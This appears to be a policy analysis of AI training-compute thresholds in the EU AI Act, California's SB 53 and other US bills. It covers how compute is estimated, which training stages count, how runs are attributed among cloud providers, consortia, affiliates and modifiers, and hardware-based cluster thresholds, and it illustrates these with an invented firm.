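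For Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model in the same family, the choice of method can determine which side of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold the model falls on. Its 70 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion training tokens give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The model card lists 7.0 million chip-hours, which give 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, almost exactly the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ at the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. I trust the architecture-based figure more here, because the 400 trillion comes from a different model. The two methods agree only if its training ran at about 25 per cent of peak speed or the hours include other work.

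### What can go wrong in an estimate

Using the peak speed for the wrong number format can double a hardware-based estimate. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in an 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed. Applying that peak and 40 per cent utilisation to Llama 3.1 405B would give an estimate of 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers may finish in half the time, but its total count stays the same. Erben and colleagues support this rule because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format. Monitoring tools cannot separate two jobs that run on one chip at the same time in different formats, so Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the lower-precision format, which tends to overstate the total.

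Erben and colleagues make an exception for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit parameters. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by a 38-fold saving in energy. But energy use does not measure the number of operations, and the exception is hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all operations equally. With a factor of 0.16, a BitNet model with Llama's parameters and training tokens would count as only 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

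Utilisation is usually between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training, according to the same study. An outsider who knows only the chips and the hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of three. The developer can measure its own utilisation, so its count should be much more accurate.

Developers also repeat some operations to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training software can delete some and recalculate them later. If it repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more. The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated operations, so a developer that counts every operation its chips performed may report more compute than it needs to.

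Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is fifteen times too high and well above the EU's threshold.

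The formula 6 × P × D undercounts the computation used in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token. The formula leaves out these operations because D includes only the tokens on which the model then trains. If the model makes many attempts and learns from only a few, the formula may miss most of the computation.

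AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate one move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so generating moves took more than 99 per cent of the computation. The program searched through many possible continuations before each move, which language models do not normally do. But reinforcement learning is becoming a larger part of language-model training. According to an estimate in the same study, about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was used after pre-training. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how most companies divide their compute.

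The hardware-based method automatically counts the compute used to generate attempts if the generation runs on the developer's own chips. The developer should still estimate this compute separately, because chips often have lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure lies within 30 per cent of it. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could fall on either side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate before training ends. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

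Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. Earlier work they cite found differences of at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

A difference of a factor of 1.4 between two estimates is close to the limit of what the Commission accepts. If a provider reports the lower estimate and the higher one is correct, the error is 40 per cent of the reported figure, which is outside the margin. If it reports the higher estimate and the lower one is correct, the error is 29 per cent, just inside the margin.

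The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average. The main text specifies the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), while the annex specifies the harmonic mean. Both give about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so the inconsistency hardly matters in practice. A bigger problem is that averaging helps only if neither method has a consistent bias. If a developer's chip-hours include a month of unrelated work, part of that error remains in the average.

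The architecture-based method lets a developer assign operations to particular stages, but the developer has to disclose the model's design and the amount of training data, which companies often keep secret. The hardware-based method needs less sensitive information and works for any training technique, but it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses work that a developer buys from a closed model running on another company's chips. Although they propose double reporting, Erben and colleagues say they prefer the hardware-based method overall for regulation. These differences also affect how well outsiders can check a declared figure.

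They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue that this amount is within the measurement error and that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but close to it the omissions are a problem because they always lower the total, whereas measurement errors can go either way. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could leave out a little under a fifth and report less than 10²⁵.

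### What belongs in the sum

An accurate count still requires deciding which operations to include. For the 10²³ indicator, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it counts cumulative training compute, which generally means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

SB 53's definition is shorter. According to the text in AGORA, the total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". California's legislators did not say whether this list is complete.

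| Stage | EU guidelines, for 10²⁵ | SB 53, for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning, generating attempts | Included under the general rule | Probably included as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
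| Failed runs | Excluded if only lessons survive; included if the developer reuses the parameters | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Merging models | Training behind the combined parameters included | Not mentioned, but may be a "material modification" |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
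| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The Commission excludes experiments and failed runs when they improve the model only through what people learned from them. Erben and colleagues agree, comparing such work to the general progress of the field. This can exclude a lot of compute. If a company abandons an expensive run, discovers why it failed and trains a much better model the next month, none of the first run's compute would count toward the new model.

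The AI Act's recitals mention synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all of a developer's samples, including those it discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. The Commission exempts publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other material on the internet.

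The exemption gives developers an incentive to publish their synthetic datasets, because they could then subtract the computation that produced the data. But publishing would also give the data to their competitors.

Companies and experts had both argued for leaving synthetic data out. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training data and that developers cannot isolate the computation behind the part that does. Counting all the samples removes the need to isolate that computation, but it doesn't help a developer that bought private data from another company and doesn't know how much computation went into it.

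Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could also use, though they acknowledge that the recital suggests including it. They would include the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training, such as AlphaGo Zero's moves, because that data would be much less useful for training a different model.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the computation used to train the teacher towards the student's total. But if the teacher generates private training data for the student, the computation used to generate that data does count, as synthetic data generation. The Llama Team used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models, so the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to pre-train the large model would not count towards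 the smaller ones.

The Commission does not count the computation used to train a reward model, which scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The annex does not specify whether the computation used to run the reward model counts. Erben and colleagues would count it.

Developers merge models by combining their parameters, for example by averaging them. Erben and colleagues would count the models' shared training once and add each model's separate training. For a mixture-of-experts model built from several existing models, they suggest counting only the largest. A model built from ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would then stay below the EU's threshold, although their total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could exploit this but have seen no sign of it. The Commission did not adopt this suggestion, and counts the training behind any existing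 parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

All of this assumes that one company does all the work. If another company trains the model further, there is a separate question of who is responsible for the total compute.

### One model on both sides of the threshold

Suppose Harrow, the invented firm, develops a dense model with 100 billion parameters. An older Harrow model with 200 billion parameters generates some of the training data, which Harrow keeps private. The table uses six operations per parameter per token for training and two for generating text.

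| What Harrow does | Compute, in 10²⁴ FLOP | Counts under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trains the model on 12 trillion tokens | 7.20 | Yes |
| Fine-tunes it on 200 billion tokens | 0.12 | Yes |
| Trains a copy on 500 billion tokens of computer code and merges it with the main model | 0.30 | Yes |
| Generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts for reinforcement learning | 1.00 | Yes |
| Trains on 1 trillion of those tokens | 0.60 | Yes |
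| Has the older model write 4 trillion tokens of training data, and keeps a quarter | 1.60 | Yes |
| Abandons an earlier pre-training run and deletes its parameters | 2.00 | No |
| Runs small experiments | 0.90 | No |
| Trained the older model on 8 trillion tokens | 9.60 | No |

The EU total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission would presume the model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which gives 7.2 × 10²⁴. Counting all the training that updated the model's parameters gives 8.2 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would also count the reinforcement-learning attempts, but not the reusable synthetic data, for a total of 9.2 × 10²⁴. All three totals are below the EU threshold. If Harrow counted every row, its total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵.

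Harrow could also reduce its total under the EU guidelines to 9.2 × 10²⁴ by making the older model's data public, without changing the model's capabilities. Even if Harrow kept the data private, its estimate could fall below the threshold, because the EU total is only 8 per cent above it and a 30 per cent error is acceptable.

SB 53 would not cover this model under any of these counts, since its threshold is ten times higher. If every step were ten times larger, the stages named in SB 53 would total about 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations, including the reinforcement-learning attempts. Counting the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶, so whether Harrow was a frontier developer in California would depend on a stage that the law does not mention.

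## Whose training run it is when compute is rented, pooled or inherited

A training compute threshold needs an attribution rule, which assigns compute to a company. If a firm trains a model on its own chips, in its own building, and sells it under its own name, every sensible rule gives the same answer. The choice of rule matters when one company owns the chips, another designs the model and a third sells it.

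### Four possible rules

Legislators could attribute a training run to the owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre, the party that directs the training or the party that releases the model.

Ownership is the simplest to establish, because few companies own chips on this scale and their purchases leave records. But a cloud company that rents out chips often doesn't know what its customers are training and has no way to test the finished models. Under an ownership rule, it could owe safety reports on a model it had never seen. A data centre operator is in much the same position. It can measure how much power the chips draw and for how long, but it may supply only the building, electricity and cooling.

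The party that directs the training chooses the model's design and data, so it can calculate the total compute in advance and change its plans if a test goes badly. But two companies can direct the training together, and outsiders may not know how they divided the work. It is easier to see who releases a model, because the seller's name is on the product. However, a duty that begins at release does not protect the model's parameters during training, and a model used only inside the company may never have a seller.

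The state laws assign training compute to whoever directs the training, and none of the laws and bills compared earlier assigns it by who owns the chips or runs the data centre. SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use". A company can use computing power it doesn't own, so when a customer trains a model on rented chips, the compute counts towards the customer's total rather than the cloud company's.

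Illinois, New York and the FRONTIER Act also base coverage on who trains the model. Davis Wright Tremaine says New York's amended Act covers those who initiated the training too, so the summary in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* probably just omits the wording on initiating training.

The EU gives more weight to who releases the model. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. If one company trains a model for another and the client sells it, the European Commission treats the client as the provider.

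A company can become the provider of a model it did not train, even against the developer's wishes. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a firm outside the EU and clearly rules out any distribution or use in the EU. If the firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission considers the firm the model's provider. The firm then has to document the model, although it took no part in the training.

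The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines a developer broadly, combining several rules. This leaves few gaps, but it can give several companies the same duties for one model.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, has the most explicit wording for a rule based on who directs the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued for regulating companies instead of models. The draft defines a developer as someone who sets the objectives of the training and also "performs or directs" the training or release. A contractor that trains a model to a client's specification performs the training but does not set its objectives, so only the client would be the developer.

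### Five cases

The first table applies the four rules to Harrow, the invented firm, in five arrangements. Corbel, Dunmore and Pell are also invented.

| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Operator of the data centre | Party that directs the training | Party that releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rented chips:** Harrow rents chips from Corbel, a cloud company, in a building that Dunmore runs | Corbel | Dunmore | Harrow | Harrow |
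| **Model built for another firm:** Harrow uses its own chips to train a model for Pell, which set the objectives and sells the model as its own | Harrow | Harrow | Pell sets the objectives, Harrow runs the training | Pell |
| **Consortium:** Harrow and four universities pool their chips and publish a model jointly | Each member, for its share | Each member, for its share | The coordinator, or all the members | The consortium |
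| **Many owners:** Harrow coordinates a run on machines that 500 owners lend it, and publishes the model | 500 owners, for small shares | 500 owners, for small shares | Harrow | Harrow |
| **Parent and subsidiary:** Harrow's subsidiary uses Harrow's chips to train a model, which it sells | Harrow | Harrow | The subsidiary, unless Harrow sets the objectives | The subsidiary |

The second table gives the results under the Commission's guidelines and SB 53's definitions, assuming that each model passes the relevant compute threshold.

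| Arrangement | Provider under the EU guidelines | Frontier developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Harrow | Harrow |
| Model built for another firm | Pell | Harrow, which trained the model. **No clear answer** on whether Pell also "initiated" the training |
| Consortium | Usually the coordinator, but possibly the consortium itself, depending on the case | **No answer** for joint projects |
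| Many owners | Harrow, under the general definition | Harrow. **No answer** if nobody coordinates the run |
| Parent and subsidiary | The subsidiary, if it sells under its own name. **No answer** for a brand that the whole group shares | The subsidiary. Harrow's revenue counts towards the subsidiary's size, but its compute does not |

A training run on rented compute is the easiest to assign, but customers can also rent the model itself. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over its parameters. The Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and says that control of the parameters may be an important factor. A customer that only uploads its data and receives access to an adapted model may therefore have none of a provider's duties.

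When one firm builds a model for another, who counts as a developer under SB 53 can decide whether the strictest duties apply. Suppose Harrow, which earns $100 million a year, builds a model for Pell, a supermarket chain that earns $2 billion. They are not affiliates, so only Harrow's own revenue counts toward its size. If Harrow is the sole frontier developer, nobody has to publish a risk framework. If Pell also "initiated" the training by ordering the model, Pell is a large frontier developer and must publish one.

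It is harder to decide whose training run it is when a consortium trains the model. If Harrow and the four universities each contribute 3 × 10²⁵ operations to one model, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but no member has used more than 10²⁶. A court could treat the coordinator as having initiated the whole run, or it could decide that nobody "used" enough computing power to be a frontier developer. The members could avoid this doubt by setting up a joint company to train the model, because that company would have used all the computing power.

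New York avoids part of the problem with exemptions. According to Morrison Foerster, the amended RAISE Act does not apply to accredited universities engaged in academic research or to the Empire AI Consortium, which provides shared computing power to New York research institutions. A consortium with a commercial member such as Harrow would still need a rule for attributing its training runs.

### A run on many owners' machines

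An ownership rule works worst when hundreds of people lend machines to the same run. If 500 owners contribute equally to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, each supplies 2 × 10²³, or 1/500 of the American threshold. A rule based on who directs the training assigns the whole run to its coordinator.

Runs of this kind appear to have been small so far. A well-documented example is INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on about one trillion tokens, using machines from contributors in several countries. The architecture-based formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for its training. It is probably no longer the largest such run.

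| | Training compute | Compared with INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1 |
| EU indicator for general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 times higher |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 170 times higher |
| Threshold in the three state laws | 10²⁶ operations | About 1,700 times higher |

INTELLECT-1 would be easy to assign under most rules because a company was in charge, but a run without a coordinator would be much harder. Suppose a group publishes training software that lets any compute owner join and distributes the work automatically. The contributors may all have trained the model in some sense, but none of them controls it. A law could assign the run to whoever wrote the software or chose the data, but neither SB 53's definitions nor the Commission's examples of providers cover this arrangement.

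### What affiliates add

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same words. Both laws count affiliates' revenue, but neither adds affiliates' compute in determining whether a company is a frontier developer.

If Harrow's subsidiary is a large frontier developer only because of Harrow's revenue, the subsidiary is still responsible for the reports and the risk framework. Owning the subsidiary and its chips does not by itself make Harrow a frontier developer, although Harrow might be one if it ordered the training.

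SB 53's definitions do not specify what counts as control. This matters little for a wholly owned subsidiary, but it leaves unclear whether either company controls a joint venture in which each holds 50 per cent. Under Ball's draft, a company controls another if it has 25 per cent or more of the voting interests, can appoint most of the board or otherwise has a controlling influence. Both partners in the 50-50 venture would therefore be its affiliates. If five partners held 20 per cent each, a partner would be an affiliate only if it had control in another way.

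A 25 per cent test would also affect cloud companies that invest in AI laboratories. If Corbel owned 30 per cent of a laboratory's voting shares, the two would be affiliates, even if another shareholder owned the other 70 per cent. Ball's draft applies its safety duties to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months, including spending by affiliates under common control, and sets no compute threshold for those duties. Corbel's spending on its own AI research could therefore help bring a fairly small laboratory under the rules.

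The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Suppose Harrow's subsidiary has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over three years and earned $10 million in revenue, while Harrow has earned $6 billion. If Harrow owns the subsidiary through a holding company, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer under the bill. If Harrow owns it directly, the subsidiary is not a large frontier developer, because its own revenue falls short of the $50 million test.

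Congress surely did not intend this, and a court might read the definition more broadly. Adding the words "directly or", as California did, would remove the doubt.

### The EU's one-third rule for modifiers

A modifier further trains a model that someone else made, so the finished model's total training compute includes some that the modifier did not pay for or control. If the law counted all of this inherited compute against the modifier, a student who fine-tuned a very large open model overnight could be classified as a frontier developer. But a company could take a model just below the limit, train it much further and still avoid a frontier developer's duties if none of the inherited compute counted.

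Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for a modifier to become a provider is 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm that modifies the model using 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (27 per cent of the original compute) does not normally become a provider, but a second firm that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (40 per cent) normally does. Because the original is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the second firm's version is too. That firm must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk.

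A modifier that becomes a provider has much lighter duties if the original and modified models are both ordinary general-purpose models. It needs to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because larger models take more compute to train on the same extra data. Under a fixed limit, a company could make far-reaching changes to a small model before becoming a provider, but could reach the limit on a very large model with a modest amount of data.

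The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. It can do that in general terms, but it may not know who has downloaded the model or what they plan to do with it.

Generating private synthetic data can put a modifier above the threshold. If the first modifier also spends 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP generating private training data, its contribution seems to rise from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The compute used to generate this data would not count if the original model were outside the systemic-risk class.

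### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. A modifier that has not received the figure should estimate it if possible. Otherwise, the Commission replaces the original model's compute with the legal threshold for that model's class. The modifier's threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

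This fallback is usually stricter than the normal rule. The modifier that adds 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the model of 3 × 10²⁵ is below the normal limit if it knows the original figure, but well above the fallback of 0.33 × 10²⁵ if it does not. The gap is widest for a model just under the systemic-risk threshold. If the original took 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the normal limit is 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the fallback for models below that threshold.

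A modifier therefore has a strong reason to ask for the figure or make a reasonable estimate. The original developer has less reason to help, because the modifier takes on the extra duties if the figure stays secret.

The fallback can also be too lenient. The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 1.7 × 10²⁴, but a modifier that could not estimate the original model's training compute would use the higher fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

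### Is a third the right fraction?

The Commission says that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the threshold is high. An estimated fifth of its training compute came after pre-training, which equals only a quarter of the compute used before. This later training turned a general language model into a much better reasoner, yet a separate company that did the same work would not have passed the threshold.

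Some dangerous changes need far less compute. A modifier can often weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, using well under 1 per cent of the original compute. The Commission could still treat this as a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only an indicator, but a modifier reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect that.

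Another gap arises when a model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only after a second firm modifies it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated firm adds 0.2 × 10²⁵. The modified model's total, including the inherited training, is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the modifier has added only 22 per cent of the original training compute, so it is not normally a provider, and the original developer never passed the threshold. No provider would have systemic-risk duties for the modified model unless the Commission looked beyond the compute indicator.

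### SB 53 on the same case

California's SB 53 would not cover either modifier in the EU example, because even the larger addition brings the total to 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the law's threshold. If every figure were ten times higher, the original would be a frontier model, and whether the law covered the modifiers would depend on how a court read two parts of the definition.

A developer that modifies another developer's model seems to inherit the original developer's compute total, because the law counts computing for "the original training run" as well as for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". However, the words "has used, or intends to use" suggest counting only what the modifier used.

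| Original model | Modifier adds | EU one-third indicator | SB 53, counting only the modifier's compute | SB 53, counting inherited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | Not a provider | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ | Provider | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
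| 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Not a provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | Not a provider | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The broad reading has an absurd result in the last row, where the modifier used only about as much compute as one A100 can provide in half a week. It also fits badly with the legislators' wish to spare smaller companies. The narrow reading is more sensible there, but in the third row it leaves a model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations without a frontier developer, because neither company used more than 10²⁶.

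A Senate amendment to Illinois's SB 315 provided that the original developer was not responsible for a version of its model that an unaffiliated person created. That person would be the frontier developer of the new version if it met the definition's requirements. The amendment settled who was responsible, but not whether the compute used to train the original model counted toward that person's total. In the bill's final text, the amendment's sentences on this no longer appear between the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model".

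California's vetoed SB 1047 had a clearer rule for fine-tuning a covered model, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. A modifier would have needed to know only that the original was a covered model, not exactly how much compute had gone into it. The rule would have covered the modifiers in the first, second and fourth rows if their fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and excluded the one in the last row. It would not have resolved the case in the third row, where the original was below the threshold for covered models.

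The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered distillation, which transfers a model's abilities to another model without copying its parameters. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the December 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Morrison Foerster's summary of the amended definition mentions only the original run and later modifications. A distilled model is a new model rather than a modified version of its teacher, so under that definition it would probably have to exceed 10²⁶ operations on its own.

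### How a total can be divided

Companies can split a model's training compute between them for ordinary commercial reasons, such as specialising in different stages, or to stay below a limit, and the legal result can be the same in both cases.

Suppose Harrow plans a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. One subsidiary trains the model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ and hands the parameters to a sister company, which adds 0.7 × 10²⁶. On the narrow reading of SB 53, neither subsidiary is a frontier developer. The affiliate definition does not change this, because it combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Harrow might still have "initiated" the whole run, but a regulator would need to show that Harrow was behind the plan.

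The EU rules deal with this more easily. If the same split happened at a tenth of the scale, the second company would have added compute equal to 88 per cent of the original, so it would become a provider. Its total would include the first company's training, so the model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission also treats all later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model, so a provider could not divide the total by hiring a series of contractors.

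A chain of unrelated modifiers is harder for the EU to handle. The guidelines compare each modification with the "original model", but do not specify whether this means the first model in the chain or the version that the latest modifier received. If it means the latest version, eight successive additions of just under a third would multiply the total almost tenfold without any modifier becoming a provider. If it means the first model, eight additions could still bring the total to 3.7 times its starting value. The guidelines also do not specify whether one firm must add up smaller modifications it makes at different times.

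Renting from several clouds does not change a developer's total under any of these laws. If Harrow divides a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations equally between three cloud companies, Harrow has still used 1.5 × 10²⁶. The split would matter under a rule that assigned compute to chip owners, since each cloud company would be assigned only 5 × 10²⁵. Splitting the run also makes it harder to detect, because each company's records cover only its own part. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent way to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by spreading out its training.

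### How a law could add the parts together

The simplest remedy is to count affiliates' compute as well as their revenue. A clause could include in a developer's total all compute that the developer or its affiliates used to train the model, or any earlier model from which the model takes parameters. Harrow's two subsidiaries would then each have a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶.

The clause should add up compute only over one model's training history. If it added up compute for every model in a corporate group, five subsidiaries that each trained an unrelated model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would together pass 10²⁶, although no single model did. Adding across models makes more sense for a test of a company's overall size. New York's December text added up spending this way, applying its $100 million test to all of a developer's frontier models together.

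Counting affiliates' compute does not help when the companies have no common owner. A rule based on control of the training can cover these cases because it depends on who set the objectives, who could stop the run and who held the parameters at the end. Under Ball's wording, a laboratory that directed three independent contractors would be the developer even if it owned no chips and ran none of the training itself. Control is harder to prove than ownership, which is documented in purchase records and share registers. A regulator may need contracts and internal messages to establish who made the decisions.

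An anti-avoidance clause goes further by requiring the regulator to ignore an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a duty. Tax and merger laws have long used such clauses, but SB 53's definitions do not include one. A version for compute could treat several companies as one developer if they divided a training run mainly to keep each below the threshold.

An anti-avoidance clause can cover arrangements that legislators did not foresee, but it is less predictable than a numerical rule. A company that buys a half-trained model because it is cheaper than starting again has a good commercial reason, and should not have to guess whether a regulator will believe that. The clause would also miss unrelated modifiers who built up a very large model without planning to avoid the law.

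Counting inherited compute solves that problem without inquiring into motives, provided the law sets a minimum for the modifier's own contribution. A law could make a modifier a frontier developer if the model's whole training history exceeded 10²⁶ operations and the modifier and its affiliates contributed at least, say, 10²⁵. This would cover the case in the third row of the SB 53 table and exclude the student. It would still miss a chain of modifiers who each added slightly less than 10²⁵, so the law would need an anti-avoidance clause for modifiers who coordinated their work.

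## Thresholds set on hardware instead of training runs

A hardware threshold applies to a company based on the computing equipment it has, regardless of how the company uses it. A regulator can therefore learn about a large cluster before anyone starts a training run on it, and doesn't have to work out afterwards which of several companies the run belonged to. But the threshold also covers equipment that will never be used to train a frontier model.

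### What a hardware threshold counts

Most hardware thresholds are set on either the combined peak speed of a set of chips or the number of chips in it. Which chips belong to the set depends partly on how they are networked and where they are located. Chips that exchange data quickly can work on one large model together, but the same chips spread across ten cities with ordinary internet connections would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

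Regulators could add memory speed and the speed of the links between chips to the test. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer to set limits on operations alone, because these measures are complex and vary too much to make a clear trigger.

A threshold could also be based on electricity use. A July 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running finished models), simulation or synthetic data generation. The order uses this definition to speed up building permits, not to identify developers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts, so 100 megawatts would run roughly 100,000. As chips become more efficient, a fixed power limit allows more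 operations. Power use is also a poor guide to a facility's purpose. Ansari notes that climate simulation and financial modelling can produce similar meter readings.

### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

The Federal Register (2023) contains the best-known hardware threshold, in section 4.2 of President Biden's order. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order covered any computing cluster that met three conditions:

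- its machines were in a single data centre
- data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", so that two machines belonged together if a chain of such connections joined them
- its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The words "for training AI" described what the hardware could do, so the requirement applied however the owner used it. A weather agency whose supercomputer used enough AI chips would have had to report it, and so would a company that used such a cluster only to answer chatbot queries.

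The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained certain large models. Until the department chose its own criteria, a model qualified only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on a cluster that met the cluster test. A foreign customer could have stayed outside this definition by training the same model for longer on a smaller cluster.

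### Converting speed into a training total

The order set a threshold speed but didn't specify a number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit or 100,000 in 16-bit. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format, and developers can train large models partly in 8-bit numbers, so the lower count is safer for a company deciding whether to report.

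Rearranging the earlier hardware-based formula gives the time T that a cluster with peak speed S needs to reach a training total C at utilisation U:

T = C / (S × U)

A cluster exactly at the order's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations (10²⁶ / (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds).

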